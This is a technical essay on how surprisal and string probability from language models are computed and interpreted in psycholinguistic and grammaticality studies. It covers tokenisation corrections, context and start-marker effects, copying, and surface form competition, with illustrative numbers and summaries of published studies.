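"Matron" is now nine times as probable as "mat", as it should be. The correction has moved 3.3 bits from "in" to "mat" and left their total unchanged. The same happens in longer stretches, because the B after each word multiplies that word's probability and divides the next one's. All the Bs cancel except the one before the first word and the one after the last. Whole-sentence scores, such as BLiMP's, therefore hardly change, while scores for a single word can change a lot.

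The first word of a text needs its own version of the formula, since these tokenisers usually put no space in front of it. This affected *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), where some target words open their sentences. The paper put a special start marker before the sentence to give the first word a context.

### Which comparisons are exposed

Summed surprisals are most likely to mislead when an experiment compares two words in the same context and one is the beginning of the other. This often happens with English verbs, because the singular form is usually the plural form plus "s". In "The farmer near the clerks yodel/yodels", if the tokeniser splits "yodels" into the tokens for "yodel" plus "s", the probability computed for "yodels" is the probability for "yodel" times the probability of "s", which is below 1. The plural verb then gets the higher probability in every context,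 whatever the model has learned about agreement. Hu and colleagues' rule requires the right choice with both a singular and a plural subject, so the model would fail the item without having made a grammatical mistake. Common verbs mostly avoid this problem because both forms have their own tokens.

Comparing the same word in two contexts is safer, because the error cancels if B, the probability that a new word comes next, is about the same in both. That often fails at clause boundaries, where a comma or full stop may come next instead. In the garden-path sentence "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", researchers measure how much a comma after "scratched" would lower the surprisal of "took off". Without that comma, if the model treats "the vet with his new assistant" as the object, it will give a high probability to the clause ending after "assistant",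 probably with a comma. Suppose this later comma has a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a new word, but a probability of only 0.05 when there is a comma after "scratched". The usual method adds the surprisal of having no comma after "assistant" to the surprisal of "took". This adds 1.3 bits in the version without the early comma and 0.1 bits in the version with it, so about 1.2 bits of the measured garden-path effect come from the missing later comma rather than the verb.

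Oh and Schuler found that their correction lowered the estimated garden-path effects in sentences of this type, which contrast transitive and intransitive verbs. The missing comma is a likely reason. They also point out that human readers can see whether a comma follows a word while they are reading that word. Those 1.2 bits are still good evidence about whether the model misread the sentence, since a model that had not taken "the vet" as the object would have had less reason to expect a comma. They become a problem when a researcher compares the model with people word by word.

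### Effects on predicted reading times

Pimentel and Meister reran an analysis of how well surprisal predicts reading times, using four English datasets, four sizes of GPT-2 and seven of Pythia. They measured how much a regression improved when they added surprisal to it. Corrected surprisals improved the regression more than uncorrected ones in all 44 combinations of model and dataset, but only three of the differences were individually significant. For the smallest GPT-2, the correction increased the improvement by about 5% on one dataset and 1% on another. Across all models together, the correction's benefit was significant in each dataset, and the same pattern appeared in seven other languages. The correction did not change the main conclusion of the earlier work, that surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well.

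They also reran a study of why some words are longer than others. Corrected surprisals correlated less strongly with word length than uncorrected ones did. The original conclusion that frequency is the best predictor of a word's length again held.

Oh and Schuler found the opposite on reading times, with corrected surprisals fitting worse. The correction moves surprisal between neighbouring words, and Pimentel and Meister's regressions also included the three preceding words, so they could still use much of the surprisal that had moved. With effects this small, the details of the regression could determine which version fits better. The case for the correction doesn't depend on a better fit, because the uncorrected word probabilities add up to more than one and so are not a probability distribution over words.

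In *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024) dispute that a word's surprisal should include the space after it. A person in a self-paced reading experiment knows that there is a space both before and after the word on the screen. Eye-tracking researchers have traditionally counted the preceding space as part of a word's region, because readers tend to look just left of the word's centre. Some newer datasets split the space on the screen equally between the two words, which is impossible with a single character in a string. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the data to determine which word the space belongs with.

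This is a good argument about which surprisal to pair with which reading time, but it doesn't make 0.02 the probability of the word "mat". Pimentel and Meister add that no single string of characters is equivalent to a word, since a word can end with a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text.

The placement of the space can matter. Kiegeland and colleagues tested both placements with GPT-2 on eye movements from 46 people reading Wikipedia excerpts. Surprisal significantly improved predictions of first-fixation duration when the space belonged to the preceding word, but not when it belonged to the following one. It improved predictions of total reading time with both placements.

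### Punctuation and languages without spaces

B depends on which tokens count as starting a new word. If only spaces separate words, "word's" is one word and "textbook." includes its full stop. If punctuation marks and endings like "'s" are separate units, tokens that begin with them must also count towards B.

Kiegeland and colleagues argue that no fixed list of tokens can settle this. A comma is part of the number in "1,000" but separates clauses in "end, he said". An apostrophe is part of the word in "don't" but marks possession in "cat's". They also object that the 2024 formalism treats a name at the start of a text and the same name after a space as two words. Several recent studies have left out words next to punctuation, although research has long found that commas affect reading.

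They instead choose the units first and then convert the model to those units. They write the rules for dividing text as a small machine that reads characters and inserts separators, for example before a comma unless a digit follows. The probability of a sequence of units is then the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that the rules map to it. It is still hard to decide which units are best, because different units produce different numbers of observations, so improvements in the regressions aren't comparable between them.

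Written Chinese usually has no space to mark the end of a word, and the division into words can be ambiguous. Kiegeland and colleagues give the example 乒乓球拍卖完了, which can mean that the auction of ping-pong balls is over or that the ping-pong paddles have sold out, depending on whether 拍 belongs with the character after it or the one before. Their method assumes a single division for each string, so it doesn't cover such cases.

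Chinese reading-time datasets come already divided into words, which often don't match the model's tokens. A token can contain several words, a word can take several tokens, and the two can overlap without either containing the other. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) uses the smallest stretches of text that start and end at both a word boundary and a token boundary. This avoids splitting a token, but the resulting value may belong to more than one word.

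### One string, many token sequences

Even with the boundaries settled, the sum can be slightly too high. A tokeniser might always split "probability" into "_prob" and "ability", but the vocabulary would also let a model spell it as "_p", "r", "o", "b" and so on. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so all these spellings have one too. The probability of the string is the sum over all of them:

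P(string) = Σ P(token sequence), for every token sequence that spells the string

Summing token surprisals counts only the tokenizer's standard split of a word, but the model also gives some probability to other splits. If the standard split has a probability of 0.0100 and all the others add 0.0005, the word's true surprisal is 0.07 bits lower than the sum. The difference should normally be small because models are trained mostly on standard splits.

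The error can be much larger when the experimenter wants the surprisal of part of a token. The probability that the next letters are "mat" isn't 0.02 either, because words like "match" and "matter" probably have their own tokens, which also count. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore propose converting a model's token probabilities into character probabilities by adding up the probabilities of all token sequences that cover the required characters, including those whose last token runs past the end. The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the string, so they use an approximation that keeps only the most promising ones.

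### Choosing the region

With probabilities over characters, researchers can use the surprisal of one stretch of text to predict the reading time of a different stretch. Giulianelli and colleagues call the text whose reading time is measured the region of interest, and the text whose surprisal is used the focal area. In their example, "Anne lost control and laughed," a reader who skips "control" must decide to do so while looking at an earlier word, with only the first few letters of "control" in clear view. The surprisal of "con" could therefore predict skipping better than the surprisal of the whole word.

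In data from people reading English, the surprisal of a word's first three characters best predicted whether readers skipped the word, out of ten focal areas (the spans of characters whose surprisal is used as the predictor). The surprisal of the whole word was the worst predictor, improving the regression only about half as much. The results for reading times were less consistent. On two of the four datasets, including some characters from the next word improved predictions for at least one measure. On the other two, the first few characters predicted reading times about as well as the whole word.

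Freedom to choose the focal area also makes it easier to find a good fit by chance. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* objects that word boundaries and character-level predictions add assumptions about what readers predict without changing the supposed link between surprisal and attention. A researcher who tries ten focal areas and reports the best one has tested surprisal theory less severely than one who chose the area in advance. The skipping result avoids most of this criticism because earlier experiments with readers had already singled out the first three letters.

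### Stopping at the first token

Some studies use only the first token of a word, most often to estimate entropy, the average surprisal of all the words that could come next. Entropy measures how uncertain a reader is before seeing the word. Calculating it exactly would mean covering an unlimited number of possible words, so researchers use the distribution over the next token instead.

First-token entropy understates uncertainty about the next word. If a model were certain that the next token was "_mat", the first-token entropy would be zero. But if the word had a 0.9 chance of being "matron" and a 0.1 chance of being "mat", the entropy over words would be 0.47 bits.

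Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, estimated word entropy by having GPT-2 complete 512 possible next words in each context and averaging their surprisals. First-token entropy was consistently lower than this estimate, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions. An error that varies by word type is worse than a constant one, which a regression can simply absorb.

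On a large self-paced reading dataset from 181 people, replacing first-token entropy with the full estimate raised the improvement in log-likelihood from 29 to 72. With a version of entropy that gives more weight to improbable words, the improvement rose from 60 to 272. Improvements were much smaller on eye-tracking data, where the first-token version of ordinary entropy often did better. Clark and colleagues note that the problem should be smaller for models with larger vocabularies, since more words fit into one token.

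Counting words in tokenised text creates a similar problem. A program that searches for the tokens of "good" will also find them at the start of "goodness". *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) avoids this by checking that the next token begins with a space or that the text has ended.

### What current tools do

Two years after the correction appeared, the documentation for common software still describes the simple method. As of November 2026, the examples on the PyPI page for *minicons*, a Python package for this kind of experiment, score text with a plain sum or average of token log-probabilities. rOpenSci's *causal predictability* page describes R functions that return a predictability value for each word, with options to ignore punctuation or to remove the separating space for languages like Chinese. Neither page mentions a correction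 for word boundaries. Pimentel and Meister have released a Python package, wordsprobability, that applies their correction.

Published studies also vary in how they calculate word surprisal. *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes summing GPT-2's token surprisals for each word. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* warns that how researchers combine tokens can affect their results. If a paper reports "word surprisal" without giving the formula, readers can't tell which quantity it used.

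Masked models such as BERT, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides, need a different correction. If a researcher hides only one token of a word at a time, the model can easily predict it from the rest of the word. In an example from the minicons documentation, this method gives the three tokens of "souvenir" in "The traveler lost the souvenir." a total surprisal of less than 0.1 bits. The package also offers a method by Kauf and Ivanova (2023) that hides the later tokens of the same word as well, which raises the total to about 21 bits.

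## What does the measure assume about the context?

Surprisal is always relative to a context. If an experimenter runs a test sentence by itself, the values measure the model's predictions with no preceding text, yet papers usually report them as a property of the model. Doing so assumes that a lone sentence is a normal input, that the start-of-text marker is harmless, that earlier text would not have changed the result, and that the model treats the words as the experimenter intends.

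It helps to write the context into the formula. For a minimal pair with an acceptable sentence x and an unacceptable sentence x′, both following a context c, the difference in surprisal is:

d(c) = S(x′ | c) − S(x | c)

The model passes if d(c) is positive. Benchmarks such as BLiMP normally check this only for an empty c.

### A sentence with nothing before it

BLiMP sentences are about 4 to 30 tokens long. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* that models typically train on sequences of 512 to 1,024 tokens, into which developers pack many sentences. The model does see short contexts at the start of each training sequence, but in a sequence of 1,000 tokens, only 3% of the predictions fall within the first 30 tokens.

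Isolation also affects people's judgments. Bernardy, Lappin and Lau (2018) found that context raised people's ratings of ill-formed sentences and lowered their ratings of well-formed ones. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes this kind of compression effect and adds that related text before a flawed sentence can help by clarifying what the sentence is about. Presenting sentences in isolation may therefore exaggerate the contrast between well-formed and ill-formed sentences that readers notice in running text.

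An empty context also leaves the first token without a surprisal. "These cats are numerous" and "This cats are numerous" differ only in their first word, so a program that starts counting at the second token would leave out the surprisal of the one word that differs.

### The start-of-text marker

Many developers avoid this problem with a special marker at the front of every training sequence. Llama and Mistral models use one, while Qwen and Pythia models do not, according to Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*

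The marker also affects how the model processes the rest of the text. A transformer draws on earlier tokens through attention weights, which must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, much of the weight goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the marker to the 16th position in Llama-2-7B. The marker still drew heavy attention, and so did the new first token.

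Omitting the marker can greatly increase surprisal. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes small models, of roughly 120 million parameters, trained with and without a fixed marker. When a model had always seen the marker in training, omitting it raised the average surprisal from 3.9 to 10.9 bits per token. Including or omitting the marker barely affected a model trained without one.

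Public models seem less affected by a missing marker. On web text of up to 64 tokens, Peng and colleagues found that omitting it raised the average surprisal of Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.19 bits per token and lowered that of Mistral-7B by 0.07. Repeating the marker can also change surprisal. Eight in a row raised the surprisal of Llama-3.2-1B by about 1 bit per token, but two, which a script might add by accident, raised it by only 0.07.

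These are averages over ordinary text, and a shift that is equal for both sentences in a pair cancels out in d(c). But the shift may not always be equal. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change affected the model's internal states much more when the marker was missing. Many minimal pairs also differ by one word. It is safest to use the marker exactly as the developers did in training, and to report doing so.

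### Putting other sentences before the test pair

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier text affects results on BLiMP and 23 of the SyntaxGym suites. They placed the same series of sentences, called a prefix, before both members of each pair, and lengthened it step by step until the input reached about 1,000 tokens. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open models, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

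Some prefixes came from the same test suite as the pair and others from a different suite. The sentences in each prefix were either all acceptable or all unacceptable. For a pair that tests subject-verb agreement, an unacceptable prefix from the same suite is a series of sentences with agreement errors. As a control, the researchers also used unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

| Sentences before the pair | Change in BLiMP accuracy with long prefixes |
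|---|---|
| Wikipedia | No significant change |
| Acceptable, different suite | Up to 5 percentage points higher |
| Acceptable, same suite | At least 15 points higher |
| Unacceptable, different suite | Up to 20 points lower |
| Unacceptable, same suite | 50 to 80 points lower |

With the last kind of prefix, accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. The drop grew with the length of the prefix and was biggest for the largest OPT model. The overall pattern was the same on SyntaxGym.

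A model can score that far below chance only if it distinguishes the two sentences and consistently gives the unacceptable one a higher probability. This is reasonable for a system that predicts text, because another agreement error is likely after dozens of them. The result is therefore good evidence that the model encodes the grammatical contrast, even though the usual scoring rule counts it as a severe failure.

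The researchers then asked how similar the prefix had to be. In the 20 BLiMP suites with the largest effects, they modified the prefix sentences while keeping the relevant structure. For example, they added "However" or "First and foremost" at the start, attached another clause, or put the whole sentence inside a quotation. The effects shrank only slightly, though larger changes shrank them more. In the 2022 preprint, Sinha and colleagues also checked whether shared words or shared grammatical relations explained the changes in accuracy. Across individual examples, the correlations were below 0.05.

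Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models respond to abstract structure. The modifications are evidence against the simplest alternative, that a model matches particular words at particular positions. But each modified sentence still contains the original sentence word for word, and all the sentences in a BLiMP suite come from a template, so the models could be responding partly to the template's wording. Sinha and colleagues suggest replacing the content words with nonsense words, which would be a stricter test.

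The Wikipedia result is more reassuring about benchmark averages than about individual items, because average accuracy would also stay the same if as many pairs changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The prefixes were also unnatural, since the test sentences did not follow from them in meaning, and all the materials were in English.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

GPT-2 and OPT are old, and no one seems to have directly replicated these results on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure that has just occurred. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) tested seven base models released between 2023 and 2025, including versions of Gemma-2 and Qwen3.

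One study used sentences like "The woman gave the man the book" and "The woman gave the book to the man", which describe the same event with different structures. After reading one such sentence, the model completed an opening like "The student sent the". Its completions used the structure of the preceding sentence more often than when there was no preceding sentence or when that sentence had an unrelated structure. The effect was stronger when the opening repeated a noun from the preceding sentence, as in "The man sent the".

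So one preceding sentence was enough to change what fairly recent models wrote. But the preceding sentences were all grammatical, so the experiment doesn't show whether ungrammatical ones would still cause drops of 50 points or more. The drop was largest in the biggest OPT model, which gives little reason to assume that larger models are immune. Kardinata, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) found in *Assessing the Effect of Context in Multi-domain Acceptability Judgment* that context also changes the acceptability ratings that several models give, by amounts that vary with the model and subject area. However, ratings are answers to a request and can behave differently from surprisals.

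### Repetition and copying

If the target has already appeared in the context, a model that can copy from the context will give it a high probability, whether or not it is grammatical.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared this ability with human memory. They took five passages, most of them 40 to 100 words long, from transcripts of spoken stories and presented each one two to four times in a row. A hundred people read the passages one word at a time, at 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and they had to type the next word. The researchers gave the same text to the smallest GPT-2, which they had adapted to read whole words.

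The first time people and GPT-2 saw one passage, they predicted largely the same words well, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly each time, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after seeing the passage once. In a larger test without human participants, GPT-2 also predicted passages of up to 570 words almost perfectly after a few repetitions.

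Part of the explanation is a type of attention pattern called an induction head. If the context contains "the nurse walked" and the model reaches "nurse" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time, "walked", and makes that token more probable. When a 65-word passage was repeating, Vaidya and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that attended to the token 64 positions back, which is the word due next. Biasing attention towards recent words also made the model's predictions more like people's. This helped to some extent in every layer, including those without induction heads, so these heads may not be the only mechanism involved.

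Current models can copy over much longer distances. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) notes that models can recall specific words from many pages earlier, which people cannot do.

A model's copying from earlier items can ruin an experiment that presents several items in one context. In the invented numbers for "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office", the second clause had a surprisal of 38 bits with "As" and 45 without it, a licensing effect of −7 bits. If the experimenter presents the version without "As" directly after the version with it, the model can copy the second clause, and the clause's surprisal might be only 5 bits. The measured effect would then be 38 − 5 = +33 bits, a large effect in the wrong direction.

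Using different words in each item prevents this kind of copying but not the structural effects that Sinha and colleagues found. A list of unacceptable sentences from one suite is the very prefix that caused the largest drops. Psychologists face a similar problem with people, so they typically show each participant only one version of an item and mix in fillers. With a model, the experimenter can do better by clearing the context after every sentence.

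Repetition can also occur within a sentence. If the target word appears earlier in only one condition, its surprisal may be lower there because of the repetition, not the grammatical contrast.

### Text the model did not write

Because the experimenter supplies every token, a test sentence can contain tokens the model would almost never have produced. The surprisal of a later word measures how improbable that word is under the model given the preceding text, including any such tokens.

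Comparing a model's probabilities for fixed options is often useful. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) argue that this can reveal distinctions in the model's distribution that would not appear in its generated text. If one continuation has a probability of 1/1,000 and another 1/100,000, the model will rarely generate either, but an experimenter can still measure the hundredfold difference.

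A model normally processes words it didn't choose, since that is how it trains. Openings that hardly any writer would produce are a problem because the training text contains few examples of what follows them, so the model's predictions depend more on how it generalises from other text.

The context often contains a grammatical error. In "The cats is numerous", the surprisal of "is" reflects the agreement violation, but the surprisal of "numerous" depends on what the model predicts after the error. It could be high because the opening is strange, or low because the model continues as if the error were a typo. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the model has learned agreement.

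An error may also make further errors more probable. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, prefixes of unacceptable sentences lowered accuracy even when those sentences came from a different suite and so mostly broke different rules. But the prefixes contained many errors, and it is less clear how much a single error affects the rest of its own sentence.

### What kind of text is this?

The experimenter knows that "The old man the walls" is a complete sentence with "man" as its verb. The model has only the words, which could also come from a poem, a list or a sentence with a word missing. If k stands for the possible kinds of text, the probability of the next word w after context C is:

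P(w | C) = Σₖ P(w | k, C) · P(k | C)

As before, the categories are the analyst's, and the network need not represent them separately. But the formula shows how a context can change a result without changing what the model has learned. A series of agreement errors makes it more likely that the text is of a kind that contains such errors, and a paragraph of carefully edited prose should make it less likely. Questions and instructions also change what kind of text is likely to follow.

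When the experimenter presents a sentence in isolation, P(k | C) depends on what the model infers from a few words. High surprisal at the second "the" in the example could then mean that the model misread the verb, or that it puts most of its probability on ordinary prose, where such a sentence is rare.

### Where the target span should begin

The surprisal of a target excludes the surprisal of everything before it. If the two conditions open differently, some of the evidence may be in the openings, and an experimenter who measures only the target will miss it.

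In the subordination test by Futrell and colleagues, the target is the second clause, but the comma before it is already informative. A comma is almost expected after "As the doctor studied the textbook" and less likely after "The doctor studied the textbook". If a comma does follow the second version, it may itself make a second clause more probable.

Suppose the comma has a surprisal of 2 bits with "As" and 6 bits without it, while the clause has 38 and 45 bits as before. A target that begins after the comma gives a licensing effect of −7 bits. If the target includes the comma, the totals are 40 and 51 bits, and the effect is −11 bits.

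The target should begin no later than the first token at which the grammatical difference can show. A fixed target, meaning the same words after two different openings, also works well under this condition. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021), for instance, relies on fixed targets. The comparison is easiest to interpret if both openings are acceptable up to the target and only the target makes one of them ungrammatical. If the error comes earlier, surprisal at the target measures the error's after-effects.

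The end of the target is harder to choose. Some violations become certain only several words later, so stopping too early can miss them. But every additional word adds more predictions that depend on an opening the model would not have produced. Reporting surprisal token by token alongside the total lets readers see where the difference arises.

### Running the experiment

Each sentence needs a fresh context, without previous items or other versions of the same item. If the experimenter adds a prefix, it should be identical for all the versions being compared, so that any difference in d(c) comes from the test sentences. The prefix should also avoid the target words and the construction under test, unless the experiment tests their influence.

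A researcher can check whether a result depends on the empty context by repeating the test after passages that differ in length and subject. Some of these passages should lead naturally into the test sentence, which the prefixes in the 2023 experiments did not. For a harder test, the researcher can compare acceptable and unacceptable prefixes that have the same construction, length and vocabulary. Minimal pairs make this easy because each unacceptable sentence already has an acceptable counterpart.

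The results should include the spread of d(c) as well as its average. Suppose two items have an average difference of 3 bits over 20 passages. The differences for the first item range from 2 to 4 bits, so the model passes in every context. Those for the second range from −6 to 12 bits, so whether the model passes depends on which passage precedes the sentence, and a single run on the isolated sentence could have given either result.

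More passages don't make up for a small number of items. Testing 25 items after each of 20 passages gives 500 measurements but only 25 independent sentences, so the analysis has to treat items and passages as separate sources of variation.

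## What does scoring one chosen continuation assume?

However carefully an experimenter controls the context, a surprisal value describes only one string, and the model also assigns some probability to every other string that could have followed. Researchers usually use the string to test something more general. For example, they use "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" to test subject-verb agreement, or the answer "PC" to test whether a model has the idea of a computer. Either inference can fail if the string represents the rule or the idea poorly.

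### One content, many wordings

The probability of a content is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it:

P(content | C) = Σ P(string | C), for every string that expresses the content

One string therefore gives only a lower limit. Suppose a test uses the context "He replaced the hard drive in his" and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "PC" or to "car". Here are some invented probabilities:

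| Continuation | After the full context | After "in his" alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 200 |
| PC | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 200 |
| car | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |

The model fails the test because 0.05 is more than 0.04, even though it gives the two words for a computer a total probability of 0.54. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of the same content compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a correct answer in an unusual wording can score lower than a wrong answer in a common one. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

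Their correction is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It compares the probability of an answer y after the question x with its probability after a short neutral phrase that suits the task, often just the last words of the question:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log₂ [P(y | x) / P(y | neutral phrase)]

In the example, the neutral phrase is "in his". "PC" scores log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and "car" scores log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, so the right answer now scores higher. "Computer" also scores 7.6 bits, although it is far more probable than "PC".

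The two wordings get the same score because "computer" is 12.5 times as probable as "PC" in both contexts. Whenever the split between wordings stays the same, it cancels, and this is what remains:

P(content | x) / P(content | neutral phrase)

If the split changes, for example because the question is written in a formal style, the correction is only approximate. Even an exact correction measures how much the question raised the probability of the content, not how probable the content is. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that an answer that suits many questions gets a lower score for that reason.

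### How well the correction works

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 multiple-choice test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, all now outdated. The correction gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% with plain probability to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while scoring by average log-probability per token gave 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers in HellaSwag are strange whatever precedes them. The correction discounts this strangeness, because a strange answer is also improbable after the neutral phrase.

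To check that competition caused the low scores, "Surface Form Competition" reversed the items in COPA, a test of cause and effect. The original version compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". This is a fixed-target design, so the wording of the target can't favour either answer.

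With the reversed items, small changes of wording stopped mattering. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the answer from about −16 to −20. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 after either wording. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does worse than their correction. The accuracy figures support this conclusion less strongly. If competition had been lowering plain probability's accuracy, reversing the items should have raised it, but it did so for only four of the eight model sizes. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, perhaps because the reversed sentences are less natural.

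Competition between wordings is a smaller problem for minimal pairs. "There are many cats" takes probability away from both "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous", since a writer who produced either of the last two would probably have meant the same thing. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in their theory by counting the choice of wording as part of the message. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" then express two messages, each with one grammatical form. Competition is most serious when the two targets mean different things, as in tests of world knowledge.

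It also matters when researchers compare a model's probabilities with people's. In a cloze test, people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that words supplied by three people in four had a model probability of about 0.25, because the models spread their probability more evenly over the possible words. Such a word would have a surprisal of about 0.4 bits if calculated from people's responses and about 2 bits if calculated from the model's probability.

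### When competition cannot change the answer

It is hard to measure competition directly, because nobody can list every string that means the same as "PC". Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to limit its effect without such a list. They add up the probabilities of the answer options and treat everything left over as possible competition. In the worst case, all of it belongs to other wordings of the second-best option. Competition therefore can't have changed the model's choice if:

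1 − (total probability of the options) < P(best option) − P(second-best option)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, a gap of 0.20. The leftover is 0.10, so "puddle" would reach only 0.45 even if it received all of it. In the example with "PC" and "car", the leftover is 0.91 and the gap is 0.01, so competition could easily have determined which word scored higher. A leftover larger than the gap doesn't prove that it did, since the leftover may belong to unrelated words.

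Wiegreffe and colleagues then raised the total probability on the answer options by listing them in the prompt. They tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the options were labelled A to D and the prompt included one solved example, the total came close to 100% for every model.

Accuracy did not always rise with the total. For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text, accuracy was highest when the total was lowest. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the rank correlation between accuracy and the total was −0.84 for both models. For FLAN-T5 and GPT-3 text-davinci-003, which were trained further to follow instructions, the correlation was close to 1.

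A further test suggests why the total probability on the options can change without a similar change in accuracy. On MMLU, with no solved examples, showing the models the options without the question raised the total from 0 to 67% on average but changed accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points and the total by only 3. A model can get the allowed strings from the list of options, but it needs the question to choose between them. A low total therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the answer.

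The mutual information correction always helped when the prompt did not list the options. It usually lowered accuracy for the strongest models, which did best with the options listed. The inequality holds for any model, but the practical advice needs checking on current models because the ones tested date from 2023 or earlier.

It will seldom settle a psycholinguistic experiment, though, because whole clauses usually have tiny probabilities, which leaves nearly all the probability to other continuations. Listing the candidate sentences in the context doesn't solve this, because the model could then copy them.

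### Forced choice and free writing

Comparing two strings shows which is more probable, even if the model would hardly ever write either. A higher probability for "exist" than for "exists" may reflect knowledge of agreement, but if both are very improbable, it gives almost no information about the verbs in the model's own text.

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, separate two things that agreement tests had mixed together, whether a model inflects any verb correctly and whether the verbs it is likely to write are correct. Suppose that only four verb forms could follow "The keys to the cabinet", with these invented probabilities:

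| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are, 0.6 | is, 0.1 |
| exist | exist, 0.1 | exists, 0.2 |

A test that uses only "be" gives the model full marks. An equally weighted score counts each verb once, so the model gets one out of two. A model-weighted score divides the total probability of the correct forms by that of all the forms, which gives 0.7. If the model produces one of these verbs, the form will be correct 70% of the time.

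Newman and colleagues computed both scores for GPT-2 XL and three models that predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. They tested GPT-2 on 1,265 verbs instead of the few used in earlier tests. On verbs in a clause embedded under another verb, GPT-2 chose correctly 89% of the time with the usual verbs and 65% with the long list, so the usual verbs clearly made it look more consistent than it was. Its model-weighted score was 0.96, but that is a share of probability, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures.

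Testing only a few verbs can also make a model look worse. For "The senators that the skater … are young", the usual test verbs were "like", "hate" and "love", and one version of BERT wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". But the verbs to which it gave the highest probability in that position were "meet", "encounter" and "see", and it inflected all three correctly.

Some of the continuations counted as GPT-2's errors may be grammatical. "The officer experience" could continue "is overwhelming", with "experience" as a noun rather than a verb that fails to agree with "officer". This ambiguity can't explain the whole drop, because the three models that had access to the rest of the sentence scored only 0.60 to 0.67 on the same embedded clauses.

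Newer models seem to handle rare words better. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 of BLiMP's sentence types with common and with very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. Words in the rarest set occur roughly once in 6 to 60 million words. They tested base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families. Sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer, but accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the common set to the rarest.

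The losses were largest where the contrast depends on a fact about a particular word. To choose "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" over "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", a model must have learned that "loll" takes no object. Results on contrasts of word form, such as agreement, were stable or slightly better with rare words. This is reassuring for tests of agreement, though it doesn't directly repeat the 2021 experiment. White and Arase varied how common a word is in general, whereas Newman and colleagues looked at how probable a verb is in its context.

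### Pairs that predict errors a model does not make

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested the link between forced choices and free writing with two claims they expected to be false. The claims were that English-to-German translation systems often replace nouns with the vague word "Ding" ("thing") and that the systems use the genitive after prepositions that require the dative. Both errors are very rare in the systems' actual translations.

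For each claim, they took correct human translations, made a version of each with the error, and counted how often the systems gave the correct version the higher score. If forced choices predicted behaviour, the systems should have scored almost 100%. Small systems trained on the output of larger ones scored 94.7% on the "Ding" pairs and 91.2% on the genitive pairs. If the genitive score reflected how often the systems make this error when translating, they would make about 9 mistakes in every 100 such phrases.

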